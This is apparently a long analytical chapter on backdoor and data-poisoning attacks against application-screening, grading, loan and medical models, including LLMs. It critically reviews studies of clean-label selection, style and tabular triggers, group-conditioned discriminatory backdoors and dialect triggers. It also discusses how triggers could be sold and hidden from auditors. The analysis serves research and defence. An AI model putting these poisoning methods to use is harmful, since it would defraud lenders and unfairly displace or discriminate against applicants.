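Wei and colleagues used *perplexity* to measure how natural their texts were. Perplexity is low when a language model can easily predict a text. You and Lowd compared several automatic measures, including perplexity, with their readers' judgements and found poor agreement, so low perplexity is weak evidence that a person would miss the trigger.

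### The price of correct labels

The toy model shows why clean-label poisoning needs more altered examples. The supplier can add the ceremonious register only to statements from admitted applicants, and most of those are strong. If the model predicts a 95 per cent chance of admission from a statement's content alone, the example raises $v$ by only 0.05. A weak statement with a falsified "admit" label and a predicted chance of 5 per cent raises it by 0.95. At the start of training, the supplier therefore needs 19 correctly labelled examples to match the effect of one falsely labelled example.

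By the same arithmetic, the attacker should get a larger push by poisoning admitted applicants whose statements look weak. An applicant to whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance of admission produces a push of 0.7. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tested this idea in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. They trained a stand-in model on the victim's training data, ranked the examples that had the target label by the probability the stand-in gave that label, and put the trigger into the lowest-ranked ones. The stand-in did not have to match the victim's model exactly. You et al. (2023) had used a similar method.

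Kirci and Gursoy compared this with random selection for four attacks, three data sets and four models, always poisoning 2 per cent of the examples. The average success rate rose from 42 per cent with random selection to 68 per cent. That gain may be slightly too large, because in one of the random runs the model was right only 49.9 per cent of the time on a task with two classes. It had learned nothing, so the success rate of zero in that run is poor evidence about the effect of selection.

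The method is harder to use outside the laboratory because the attacker must be able to read the whole training set, which an outside supplier often cannot do. It also tends to select examples whose labels look doubtful. A careful reviewer would query an admitted applicant with a weak statement, for example, so correct labels hide the attack less well.

Most of these experiments use very short texts. The film-review sentences average 19 words and the news items 38, while a personal statement has hundreds. The style trigger worked far better on Kirci and Gursoy's longest texts, which are full film reviews averaging 234 words. When the examples were selected at random, it succeeded on 82 per cent of the long reviews and 28 per cent of the single sentences. Selecting them deliberately raised these figures to 99 and 31 per cent.

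The experiment cannot separate the effect of text length from the effect of having more examples. The set of long reviews is about three times as large, so 2 per cent of it is 450 poisoned examples, compared with 138 in the smaller set. A long text does give a model more evidence of style, which would be a problem for anyone who screens statements.

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, though it had trained on more than 20 times as much text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The result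 does not show whether a similar number of documents would be enough to plant a preference for one group of applicants, or whether that preference would survive later fine-tuning for screening.

### Does the trigger do the work?

Rewriting a text can change its meaning. If rewriting turns an unfavourable review into a favourable one, a model that answers "favourable" is correct, and it is an error to count this as a successful attack. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, looked for this error by giving the rewritten test sentences to models trained on clean data.

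Clean models already gave the target label to 79 to 91 per cent of the texts rewritten with the style attack from *Mind the Style of Text!*. On film reviews in Biblical style, a clean BERT gave that label 80 per cent of the time and a poisoned one 95 per cent, so the backdoor accounts for only about 15 percentage points. On hate speech the difference was often around one point. Shen and colleagues attribute the clean models' high rates to changes in the texts' meaning and to odd sentences, unlike anything in the training data, on which a model can only guess. They propose reporting only the difference between the poisoned and clean models' rates.

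The backdoor accounted for much more of the sentence-structure attack's success. A BERT model without the backdoor assigned the target label to 25 per cent of the restructured film reviews and to no more than 6 per cent of the other texts, so the backdoor added 73 to 95 percentage points.

There is independent evidence that rewriting can change a text's meaning. In You and Lowd's study, readers agreed with the label of only 18 per cent of the restructured reviews in the supposedly clean-label version of that attack, so most of the poison was mislabelled. In a separate experiment, Qi, Chen and colleagues used style rewriting to fool clean models, and annotators judged that just under half of the successful rewrites had kept the original sentiment.

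Still, the clean-model figures for style are hard to reconcile with later results. A study by You and colleagues used the same style program to put film reviews into Biblical style and got a success rate of 19 per cent with 1 per cent poisoning. Kirci and Gursoy got 28 per cent with 2 per cent poisoning. If rewriting alone made clean models answer "favourable" 80 per cent of the time, a lightly poisoned model should not fall so far below that. The studies used different models and settings, but those differences would have to be large to explain the gap. The summary table in *Rethink the Evaluation* also repeats the Biblical figures under all four styles, which contradicts the study's main results, so some caution about its numbers seems fair.

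Better evidence that style triggers are real is that their success depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. In Kirci and Gursoy's hate-speech experiment, the style attack's success rate rose from zero to about 60 per cent as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5 to 10 per cent. If the rewriting alone had fooled the models, the attack would have worked even at the lowest poisoning rate. The objection is therefore right about method but probably too pessimistic about style triggers, at least for the newer attacks.

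To avoid changing the meaning, those attacks prompt the language model with the sentiment the rewritten review must have, and it composes a review to fit. This would not suit a job applicant, who needs a rewrite that preserves every date and qualification. None of these experiments used job, loan or university applications, and a fair test on them would have to start with rewrites that preserve the facts.

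### Punctuation, spacing and layout

Formatting could provide a simpler trigger, such as a habit of punctuation, doubled spaces, letters from another alphabet that look like Latin ones, or an unusual order of sections. There is much less evidence for formatting triggers than for style triggers. None of the attacks above was designed to use formatting, and the most relevant finding is a precaution that You and colleagues took.

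Most of these studies use film-review sentences that have no capitals and have spaces around the punctuation. Rewritten sentences tend to have normal capitals and spacing. You et al. realised that a classifier could learn this difference instead of the style, so they converted their poisoned reviews to the format of the original sentences. They knew of no earlier work that had done so.

Some of the success that earlier studies credited to style may have come from capitals and spacing, but probably not much. The version of BERT in *Mind the Style of Text!* lowercases all text and ignores most spacing, yet the attack worked as well on it as on a related model that keeps capitals.

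A formatting trigger works only if it reaches the model. When an applicant uploads a document, a parser extracts the text, other software may tidy it, and the model's tokeniser splits it into the units the model reads. Fonts, margins and columns usually disappear at extraction, and tidying often reduces several spaces to one. The order of a résumé's sections survives if the system passes on the full text, but not if it copies employers and dates into fixed fields.

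Look-alike letters usually reach the tokeniser intact, because the file stores them as different characters. The tokeniser then breaks the word into unusual pieces, so the model receives something close to an inserted rare word. A person won't see the substitution, but a program that lists every character from an unexpected alphabet will find it at once.

The pattern has to survive parsing in both the training documents and the live application. If a lender changes its parser between the two, a layout trigger may stop working without anyone learning that it was there. If the lender moves to a model that reads images of pages, an attacker can again use fonts, margins and columns as triggers. Style triggers are less fragile because they survive any parser that keeps the words in order.

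### Language models as graders

Language models that mark essays or applications are open to the same attacks. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned such a grader by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on 100,000 answers with marks from 1 to 5, after altering 10 per cent of them. They then had it mark another language model's answers to 80 test questions. They had trained that second model to include the trigger in every answer.

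The results depended heavily on what the attacker could control. When the attacker could only contribute texts, which had to earn top marks on merit, a rare word raised the average mark only from 1.3 to 2.3, and style and sentence structure did not raise it at all. When the attacker could also set the marks, the style trigger earned the top mark 85 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent from an unpoisoned grader. Rare words earned it 25 per cent of the time and sentence structure 10 per cent.

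An attacker who could also choose which examples to alter did even better with rare words (94 per cent) and structure (87.5 per cent), but worse with style (62.5 per cent). The drop for style does not fit Tong and colleagues' general conclusion that more access makes the attack more severe.

The style trigger's best result was not well hidden either. Tong and colleagues compared the grader's marks for ordinary answers with GPT-4o-mini's. Agreement was already low for the unpoisoned grader, at 42.5 per cent, and was only 24 per cent for the poisoned one. An institution that occasionally compared its grader with a second model would have had a fair chance of noticing the drop.

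Style triggers failed in the grading experiment when the attacker had the weakest access, whereas You and colleagues achieved 92 per cent on film reviews with a tenth of the poisoning rate. The grader had to choose among five marks and was judging longer answers, and the two teams made their triggers differently, so the gap could have several explanations. But the grading experiment is arguably the closer comparison for an attacker who can only submit texts and hope that they end up in the training data.

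Tong and colleagues also attacked a model that ranks search results, much as a shortlisting model ranks applicants. They added one rare word to 10 per cent of its 200,000 training passages. The model then put a document containing that word first for 97 per cent of nearly 7,000 test queries. A recruiter who opened the top-ranked document would find a meaningless word in it, but only after the model had made the shortlist.

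## Triggers made of ordinary values in application records

Most loan applications contain little or no prose, so an attacker targeting a record-based model has to build the trigger from numbers and categories, such as the loan's amount and purpose. *Tabdoor* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) explains why methods for images and text do not carry over directly. It is a retitled version of the study whose loan models appeared earlier.

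In a greyscale image, every pixel has a value from 0 to 255, so an attacker can paint the same bright spot anywhere. The fields of a record, however, have different types and scales, so 40,000 is a plausible income but an impossible age. Categories also exclude each other. Software often stores a category as a row of yes-or-no columns, such as "tenant" and "owner", and a record with a yes in two of them is plainly wrong.

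The order of the fields in an application record carries no information, so a model trained on shuffled columns does just as well. A trigger therefore can't be a spatial pattern, like a sticker on a stop sign. A few fields also tend to dominate the decision. Changing one of them can flip a loan decision even in a model without a backdoor, whereas changing one pixel rarely affects an image classifier. This makes it hard to tell a trigger from a field that simply matters a lot.

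### Values that no honest record contains

An out-of-range value, such as an age of 130, is the easiest trigger for a model to learn because nothing in the clean training data contradicts the attacker's examples. It also ensures that no honest applicant will set off the backdoor by accident.

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested such a trigger on loan data in *federated learning*, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Each organisation trains on its own data and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which averages them. The researchers divided 1.8 million loans from the US platform Lending Club by state among 51 simulated participants.

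Three participants were attackers. For their trigger, they set six minor fields from the borrower's credit record, such as the number of bankruptcies, slightly above their highest real values. Each attacker put only two of the six into its own records, but the shared model learned to respond to all six together. Twenty training rounds after the attack, the trigger still worked on 86 per cent of test loans. When the attackers used six influential fields instead, the rate after twenty rounds was zero.

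The 86 per cent figure is fairly convincing, because a pattern with no effect should have scored close to zero. The target label was one of nine loan statuses and applied to about one loan in a thousand, and Xie and colleagues excluded loans that already had it from the test. However, the conditions favoured the attackers, who multiplied their contributions thirtyfold so that the honest ones would not outweigh them.

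Xie and colleagues also concluded that splitting a trigger among several attackers works better than giving all of it to one. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, dispute this because the split attack also had more attackers. In their 875 training runs on images, adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

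They did not test loan records. Xie and colleagues had, and splitting the trigger among three attackers worked better even when a single attacker could contribute three times. However, the three attackers together altered about three times as many records. For a group of lenders, the number of dishonest members probably matters more than how they divide the trigger.

A range check stops attacks that use an out-of-range value as the trigger. If the application form rejects an age of 130, nobody can submit that trigger, and if the lender also runs the check on its training records, the model never learns it. In federated learning, the server can't check the training records because it never sees them, but each lender can still check the applications it receives.

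### Common values in a rare combination

A trigger made of ordinary values passes every range check because each value is common and only the combination is rare. Suppose a lender has 100,000 past loans, of which 30,000 ran for five years, 10,000 were for £2,000 and 40,000 were for consolidating debts. If the three fields were unrelated, about 1,200 loans would have all three values. But few people take five years to repay £2,000, so only 15 loans have all three.

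An attacker adds 1,000 invented loans that have all three trigger values, poor credit histories and the label "repaid". The share of £2,000 loans with that label rises only from 80 to 82 per cent. The number of loans with all three values rises to 1,015, but a reviewer who assumed that the fields were unrelated would expect about that many.

The model has to learn the combination without reacting to its parts. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be 1 if an application has the corresponding value and 0 if it does not, and let $s$ stand for everything else in the application. The model's score is then

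$$s + w_1 a + w_2 b + w_3 c + v\,abc$$

The product $abc$ is 1 only when all three values are present. In the toy model used earlier for personal statements, a weak applicant with $s = -3$ has a 5 per cent chance of approval. The score has to rise by 4 for that chance to reach 73 per cent.

A model without the last term would have to spread those 4 points over the three weights, at about 1.33 each. An equally weak applicant with only two of the values would then gain 2.67 points and have a 42 per cent chance of approval. About 15 per cent of applicants would have exactly two, so the lender would soon notice the bad loans. Training would also tend to reduce these weights, because they fit thousands of clean records poorly. With the last term, $v$ can rise to 4 while the other weights stay near zero.

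A simple logistic scorecard has no term for a combination of values unless somebody adds one, so it should be hard to backdoor with three common values. Neural networks and decision trees can learn combinations without an added term, and a tree needs only three successive splits to isolate a combination of three values.

Pleiter and colleagues tested in-range triggers on 588,892 Lending Club loans, a survey of forest types and a set of particle collisions. They attacked three neural networks for records, TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, which are all based partly on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. For each data set, they set three important fields to their most common values, a combination that no record in the data had. They used a fourth, synthetic data set to study which fields make good triggers.

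Poisoning at most 3 per cent of the training set was enough for the attack to succeed almost every time, and clean accuracy barely changed. On the loan data, 3 per cent is about 11,000 loans. A company that supplies historical data could alter that many, but an employee editing records by hand probably could not.

Triggers with out-of-range values needed far less poisoning than those with in-range values. On the particle data, FT-Transformer learned an out-of-range trigger from about 20 altered records, and the in-range trigger needed up to 100 times the poisoning rate. The algebra above suggests that this is because each common value also appears in many unaltered records, where the model has to learn to ignore it.

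The choice of field matters at low poisoning rates, but the evidence on which fields work best is mixed. Xie and colleagues found that less important fields worked better, but they compared only two sets of six fields. Pleiter and colleagues tried all 60 numerical fields in their loan data and found no clear link between a field's importance and its effectiveness as a trigger. In the synthetic data, where the fields had similar distributions and differed only in importance, the more important ones worked better. By a poisoning rate of 3 per cent, even the least effective single field gave a success rate near 100 per cent when set to an out-of-range value.

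They also tried clean-label poisoning, but only with an out-of-range value in one field, so the result doesn't show that an in-range trigger works with correct labels. On the loan data, the clean-label attack needed about twice the poisoning rate of the ordinary attack. For the forest data, they measured the clean-label rate as a share of the target class alone. If they did the same for the loans, half of which had the target label, both attacks altered about the same number of loans.

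That would be a much smaller penalty than the factor of 19 in the toy model of personal statements. The difference makes sense because a model that is right only two times in three makes low-confidence predictions for most loans, whatever their label.

### One change across every field

The triggers described so far used only a few numerical or ranked fields. Tajalli and colleagues designed an attack, CatBack, that can use any field. It first replaces each category with a number that reflects how common it is. Each record is then a list of numbers, so an optimisation program can search for a single set of adjustments across all fields that moves records towards the target label. The program keeps each value within its real range, then turns the numbers back into genuine categories. The attacker applies the adjustments to some of the training records and changes their labels.

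The researchers attacked the same three neural networks and XGBoost, a method common in industry that combines many small decision trees. To attack XGBoost, they worked out the adjustments on TabNet, so the attacker did not need to know which model the victim would train. They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's AutoML, a commercial service that builds a model from a customer's table, and the service gave no warning.

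The table shows success rates (in per cent) when 2 per cent of the training records are poisoned. The target label is a high income in the census data, a customer who takes out a deposit in the bank-marketing data and a fraudulent payment in the card data. Ranges cover the four models.

| Data set | Cases with the target label | Attacker sees all the data | Attacker sees 10% of the data | Google AutoML |
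|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 24 | 93 to 99.6 | 88 to 95 | 98 |
| Bank marketing | 47 | 88 to 100 | 52 to 83 | 97 |
| Card fraud | 0.2 | 95 to 99.98 | 99.4 to 99.9 | 100 |

Tajalli and colleagues also ran the in-range attack from *Tabdoor* on their data sets. It succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time on the forest, particle and card data, but only 2 to 19 per cent of the time on the census data. The size of the data sets may explain part of this, because 2 per cent of the training records was about 520 people in the census data and 9,300 plots of land in the forest data. The common values may also have occurred together too often in the census data, where most people have no capital gains and no capital losses, for example.

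A much cruder attack, which put random valid values into about 8 per cent of the fields (roughly one field in the census data), did slightly better than CatBack against XGBoost. It succeeded 99.98 per cent of the time on the census data and 99.7 per cent on bank marketing, compared with 99.5 and 97.3 per cent for CatBack. CatBack's added complexity seems to help mainly against neural networks, so it is no reassurance to a lender that uses decision trees.

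### What the success rates measure

When the target label was "genuine", the label a card fraudster would want, CatBack's success rate was about 99.86 per cent on all four models at 2 per cent poisoning. But Tajalli and colleagues define success as the share of all triggered records that receive the target label, and 99.8 per cent of the payments in the data are genuine anyway. A model with no backdoor that catches seven frauds out of ten would also label about 99.86 per cent of payments genuine, so the result does not show that the trigger helped any fraudulent payment pass.

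The card results in the table are for the opposite label, so they measure how often the trigger made the model label a payment as fraudulent. Only 0.2 per cent of payments have that label, so chance can't explain these results. The trigger would be useless to a thief, though a saboteur might use it to block other people's payments.

The same calculation makes the bank-marketing results less convincing when the attacker sees only a tenth of the data. A pattern with no effect would score around 47 per cent in that case, and TabNet's 52 per cent is hardly better. The census results remain convincing.

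CatBack creates its trigger by searching for changes that make an unpoisoned model give the target label. The trigger may therefore be a universal adversarial perturbation, which works without poisoning. Tajalli and colleagues report no success rate for the trigger on an unpoisoned model, although the attack begins by training one, so testing this would have taken little extra work.

Pleiter and colleagues tested their in-range trigger for the particle data on unpoisoned models, which then predicted the target label for nearly 90 per cent of the test set. Nobody had optimised the trigger, but its three common values happened to be associated with the target label.

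An experiment in CatBack suggests that the trigger worked mainly because of poisoning in at least one model, FT-Transformer. CatBack tried to remove the backdoor by disabling most of the neurons in some of the model's layers and briefly retraining it. Afterwards, the trigger produced the target label for 25 per cent of census records, 23 per cent of bank-marketing records and 0.15 per cent of card payments. A pattern with no effect would produce that label about as often or more often. If the trigger's adjustments could fool an unpoisoned model by themselves, they should also have fooled the repaired one.

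Repair doesn't always make a model trustworthy, though. With SAINT, the rate stayed at 84 per cent or more on all three data sets after the same treatment. Either the backdoor survived or the adjustments work without it, and the published figures don't show which.

### Fields that an applicant can choose

To use a trigger, somebody has to put it into a live application, and many of the changes in these studies would be lies. If an applicant overstates her income and leaves out a debt, a model without a backdoor will probably raise her score too. A lender that checks payslips may catch the lie and treat it as ordinary fraud without knowing that a backdoor exists. CatBack may change even more personal fields, since its illustration from the census data compares race and family relationship before and after poisoning.

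Applicants don't control other trigger fields. For the loan data, Pleiter and colleagues used the loan's grade, sub-grade and interest rate, all of which Lending Club sets. The bankruptcies and overdue accounts in the federated study come from credit records. An attacker would need help from inside the platform or the credit bureau to change these values. The experiments show that models readily learn such triggers, but they don't show whether a borrower could ever present one.

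A loan applicant can freely choose the amount, the term and often the stated purpose, as in the worked example. Snoogle's customers likewise only had to change the last digits of the amount they asked for. None of these experiments limited the trigger to fields that applicants can freely choose, so the most realistic version of the attack on loans remains untested.

Applicants can often choose to leave a field blank, too. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used blanks as a trigger in intensive-care records. Their models used 17 kinds of measurement over 48 hours to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Each record is a grid of 816 cells, one for each measurement in each hour, and on average 57 per cent are empty because staff in an emergency don't record everything. Software fills the gaps with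 earlier or standard values and gives the model a second grid that marks which values are real. The trigger was a particular pattern of gaps that a neural network had generated to resemble those in real records.

With 0.4 per cent of the training records poisoned, the trigger worked 98 per cent of the time on a linear model. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers, which altered the measurements themselves, required poisoning 3 per cent. Joe and colleagues also gave the altered records to unpoisoned models, a comparison that is missing for CatBack. Those models told survivors from deaths much better than the poisoned models did. In another version, they aimed the trigger at patients who weighed more than 80 kilograms. To keep it from working on everyone else, they added training records of lighter patients with the same gaps and correct labels.

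A linear model can learn this presumably because the pattern covers hundreds of cells, whereas a simple scorecard should struggle with a combination of three values. The model can spread the effect thinly over those cells, and no ordinary record matches enough of the pattern to set off the backdoor.

A loan form has far fewer fields that can be left blank, but ten optional fields still allow 1,024 patterns of blanks, most of them probably rare, and an applicant can leave those fields empty without making a false statement. Whether the trigger would work on loans depends on how the lender prepares its data. Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may fail if the model gets no information about which values were missing. Pleiter and colleagues dropped every loan field with more than 30 per cent of its values missing and dealt with the remaining gaps before training, which would probably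 have erased such a trigger. XGBoost accepts missing values, so a lender that uses it may unintentionally preserve the pattern.

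## Fraud and discrimination that a trigger makes possible

A backdoor in a loan model makes no money until someone submits an application containing the trigger. The vendor that planted the backdoor can sell the trigger to applicants, as Snoogle does with its profile-cleaning service. An insider, such as one of the lender's data scientists, can give it to relatives, or to strangers in exchange for a share of their loans. Either could also work through an application coach, who already charges people for help with forms and personal statements and can suggest an odd change without arousing suspicion. The coach's clients may believe they are paying only for good advice.

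Some people pay for favorable decisions. In the 2019 US college admissions scandal, prosecutors said that parents had paid an admissions coach, Rick Singer, about $25 million to get their children into selective universities. Singer had to bribe sports coaches and test administrators, any of whom could have reported him. An admissions coach with a working trigger for a university's admissions model would need no help from inside the university.

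A trigger that is one fixed pattern is awkward to sell, because any buyer can pass it on. The seller then loses income, and a pattern that suddenly appears in thousands of applications may attract attention. (The keys that Goldwasser and colleagues describe avoid this problem, because only the seller can use them.)

### What bought approvals cost a lender

Suppose a seller arranges 1,000 approvals for loans of 10,000 dollars each. The lender's ordinary borrowers default 5 per cent of the time. The buyers, most of whom an honest model would have rejected, default 40 per cent of the time. After a default, the lender recovers part of the money and loses 60 per cent of the loan. Its expected loss in dollars is

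$$1{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 0.60 = 2{,}400{,}000$$

The same number of ordinary loans would have cost it 300,000 dollars. Interest normally covers a loss of that size, since the 950 borrowers who repay need to contribute only about 3 per cent of their loans. The 600 buyers who repay would have to contribute 40 per cent of theirs to cover the loss on the bought loans.

If the lender has 50,000 loans in total, the other 49,000 produce 2,450 defaults and the bought loans produce 400. The default rate is 5.7 per cent instead of 5. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, chance would typically move the number of defaults by about 50, and 350 extra would be an obvious anomaly. But many borrowers get into difficulty together when unemployment or interest rates rise, so a credit manager who sees 5.7 per cent will probably think of the economy first.

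A seller who wants the scheme to last should prefer customers who mostly repay. If the customers were organised criminals who never meant to repay, all 1,000 loans would default, the lender would lose at least 6 million dollars, and the default rate would reach 6.9 per cent, with many borrowers missing their first payment.

### When places are limited

A lender with enough money can approve a bad applicant without turning away a good one. Honest borrowers may still pay for it, because spreading the extra $2.1 million over the other 49,000 loans would add about $43 to each.

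Suppose a university with 200 places uses a backdoored model to rank 2,000 applicants, and ten who would have finished outside the top 200 use a trigger that moves them to the top. The applicants originally ranked 191st to 200th then lose their places. The university suffers little, since only ten of its 200 students are weaker than those it would have admitted. Almost all of the harm falls on the ten displaced applicants, who have no way of knowing about it. They were close to the cut-off, so a rejection will not surprise them.

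The seller has to limit how many applicants can buy this kind of trigger. If 400 buy it, at least half of them will be disappointed. Similarly, in experiments by Baxi and colleagues, hidden self-praise in résumés stopped helping once most candidates used it. Limiting sales should also raise the price, so that only applicants who can afford the trigger benefit.

A trigger that works equally well for anyone who has it can still favor a richer group if only members of that group buy it. For example, if 1,000 applicants from two equally qualified groups of 500 compete for 100 places, a model without a backdoor would admit about 50 from each group. If 20 members of the richer group who would have been rejected buy the trigger, they displace the 20 weakest of the original 100, about ten from each group. The richer group then gets about 60 places and the other about 40.

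Besides money, access to a trigger can depend on whom a person knows. An insider tells friends, and a coach tells clients, who may come from a handful of schools. Even free tricks spread unevenly. Zhang and colleagues found that the use of hidden text in real résumés differed systematically between demographic groups, industries and types of job.

### Triggers that work on only one group

An attacker can also build the discrimination into the model itself. A group-conditioned trigger changes decisions only for members of a chosen group, so the same pattern might cause a rejection in a woman's application but have no effect in a man's. Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) made such triggers for text classifiers in *BadFair*.

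Their first attempt failed in an instructive way. They took online comments, added a trigger only to those about the target group, and changed the labels. The trigger then worked on 97.6 per cent of the target group's test comments, but also on 97.4 per cent of everyone else's. A small extension of the earlier toy models explains why. Let $t$ be 1 if the trigger is present, let $g$ be 1 if the text concerns the target group, and let $s$ stand for everything else. The model's score is

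$$s + v\,t + u\,g\,t$$

The attacker wants a large $u$ and a $v$ of zero. But if every training example with the trigger comes from the target group, $t$ and $gt$ are always equal in those examples, so training can fit the effect with $v$ just as well as with $u$. The attacker can fix this by also adding the trigger to some examples from other groups and leaving their labels correct, which pushes $v$ back towards zero. Joe and colleagues used the same method to confine their missing-value trigger to heavier patients.

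With this change, the trigger's success rate outside the target group fell from 97.4 to 24.4 per cent. It also fell inside the group, to 79.5 per cent, so Xue and colleagues added a search for better trigger words. In the notation used so far, the search minimises

$$\sum_{i \in A} L(F_\theta(T(x_i)),\, y_t) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in B} L(F_\theta(T(x_j)),\, y_j)$$

over possible triggers $T$. Here $A$ contains the altered examples from the target group and $B$ those from other groups. The first sum is small when the trigger sends the target group to the target label, and the second is small when everyone else keeps the correct label. The factor $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two sums, which stops either from dominating. The attacker cannot see the victim's model, so $\theta$ stands for the weights of a substitute that the attacker trains on the poisoned data. The program repeatedly swaps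 single words in the trigger for ones that should reduce the total. For the online comments, this raised the success rate in the target group to 91.1 per cent and lowered it elsewhere to 21.8.

Xue and colleagues measure discrimination with a *bias score*, the difference between the model's accuracy on the target group and on everyone else. The table gives the range of their results across three language models, in per cent or percentage points, when 15 per cent of the examples carry the trigger.

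| Data set | Target group | Target label | Success in the group | Success elsewhere | Bias score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Jewish topics | Harmless | 91 to 96 | 20 to 22 | 43 to 46 |
| Twitter messages | Women | Negative | 78 to 84 | 24 to 27 | 49 to 56 |
| News items | Asia | Sport | About 95 | 9 to 14 | 77 to 79 |

The average success rate in the target group is well above 85 per cent. On texts without the trigger, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average and the bias score rose by only 0.65, so fairness statistics computed on ordinary data would show almost no sign of the backdoor. The success rates seem to exclude texts that already have the target label, although the published formula includes them. If they were included, an accurate model would have a success rate of about a quarter on news items outside the target group, because it would correctly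 label that share "sport". The reported rates for those items are much lower.

These results are less threatening to a lender or employer than they look. None of the data concerns applicants, and the groups are the subjects of the texts. For news, Xue and colleagues looked for words such as the names of Asian countries. A résumé contains similar clues, including names, pronouns and schools, but a model would have to pick them up from a few words in a long document. The best figures also depend on the attacker happening to choose a substitute model with the same design as the victim's. When the designs differed, the bias score for online comments was 35 to 38 instead of 45.5. The score was 21 when the trigger was a sentence structure, which a recruiter would be less likely to notice than inserted words. When only 1 per cent of the examples carried the trigger, the attack worked on 82 per cent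 of the target group, but also on 42 per cent of everyone else.

A model's reaction to certain words can easily be mistaken for bias against a group. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) tried to make seven kinds of model biased against male actors. They added the sentence "He is a strong actor" to film reviews and relabelled them as negative. With at least 3 per cent of the training set poisoned, many of the models called every favourable test review containing the sentence negative. At 5 per cent, BERT and a related model did so even when "strong" was replaced by a word that the attackers had not used in training. After a program paraphrased the single-sentence reviews, the share that those two models called negative fell to between 30 and 40 per cent.

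But none of the study's four measures compares the sentence with one about a woman. The attackers added no correctly labelled reviews that praised actresses, and the failed first attempt in *BadFair* suggests that, without such examples, the models may well have learned to classify any sentence about a strong performer of either sex as negative.

Nobody would knowingly add a trigger that gets them rejected, so a group-conditioned rejection requires somebody else to insert it. A recruitment agency that reformats résumés or the software that converts uploaded files into text could do this. The company using the model could also add the trigger to every live application and leave it out of the files it gives to an auditor. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and properly controlled emissions only during them.

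### A group-conditioned backdoor after further training

In *Anchoring Bias*, Luo and Shu (2026) tried to build a discriminatory backdoor that would survive if an organisation downloaded the model and fine-tuned it. They used multimodal models, which take an image and text together, and most of their tests involved medical images. In the main test, the trigger makes the model answer "melanoma" for photographs of women's skin and is supposed to leave its answers for men unchanged. The trigger is a pattern of small changes across the whole image plus some words after the question.

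The attack acts on the model's internal representation of an input, the list of numbers that it computes on the way to an answer. Write $h(x)$ for the representation of $x$. Besides the usual losses on the answers, Luo and Shu add one loss for men and one for women:

$$L_{\text{men}} = 1 - \cos\big(h(x),\, h(T(x))\big), \qquad L_{\text{women}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h(x),\, h(T(x)))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Reducing the first loss makes the model ignore the trigger in men's images, while reducing the second moves the representations of women's images away from where the model would recognise them correctly. A third loss gathers the displaced representations into a tight cluster, on the theory that later training would scatter isolated points but shift a cluster as a whole.

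The attacker also simulates the customer's training by fine-tuning the model on clean images of other body parts, then adjusts the trigger until it works on the changed model. The attacker repeats these steps before training the version it publishes.

With the trigger present, the model was 49 points less accurate for women than for men at release. Two further rounds of training, on images of other parts of the body, reduced this gap to between 28 and 33 points, depending on the training method. An adapted version of *BadFair* started with a larger gap, 56 points, and ended with only 6 to 7. On chest X-rays, where men were the target group, the gap went from 23 points to about 14 or 15. For skin images without the trigger, the final difference between the sexes was at most 1.5 points. (It was about 8 at release, in women's favour, so a careful customer might have asked questions at that stage.)

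However, the experiment may not show that the backdoor survives clean training. Luo and Shu assume an attacker with no access to the customer's data, but they also report poisoning 10 per cent of the training data "at each stage". If that includes the customer's two rounds, the attacker was renewing the backdoor. This would help explain why the gap in one model, DeepSeek-VL, unexpectedly grew from 12 points at release to about 70 after the two rounds. Luo and Shu also give two different sets of figures for what appears to be the same test, 28 to 33 points in the main results and 58 to 69 in a comparison of training methods.

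Luo and Shu also tried the trigger on skin images from a different population, collected in Argentina, and the gap was only 5 to 12 points. A bank whose customers differ from the people in the attacker's practice data might therefore get some protection from its own fine-tuning. But a bank that downloads a model advertised for loan applications in its own country probably has data much like the attacker's.

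### Triggers that people write without knowing it

If members of a group naturally write in the trigger style, nobody has to add a trigger to their requests. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as a trigger. They fine-tuned two small Llama models on ordinary requests mixed with invented AAVE requests whose answers were racist stereotypes. They then tested the models on the same requests in AAVE and in standard English. Poisoning 1 per cent of the training examples, roughly 40 out of 4,000, made the smaller model's replies to AAVE markedly more toxic but changed its replies to standard English comparatively little. The larger model was more susceptible.

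Second-language English is another natural trigger. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) attacked a search system so that it would return the attacker's documents whenever a query contained grammar mistakes. They took 27 types of mistake, such as a missing article or the wrong preposition, from a collection of essays by learners of English. The attacker had to plant about 10,000 documents among 21 million, or 0.048 per cent. People who typed correct queries got normal results.

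Neither study tested a model that accepts or rejects people. Abbas and colleagues measured the tone of written replies. In the search attack, the planted documents also contained mistakes, so the model learned to match faulty queries with faulty documents. A classifier would only have to recognise the mistakes and assign a label, which looks easier. The success of style triggers on film reviews suggests that this would work. But learner English varies widely, and a trigger broad enough to cover most second-language writers would also cover many native speakers who write carelessly.

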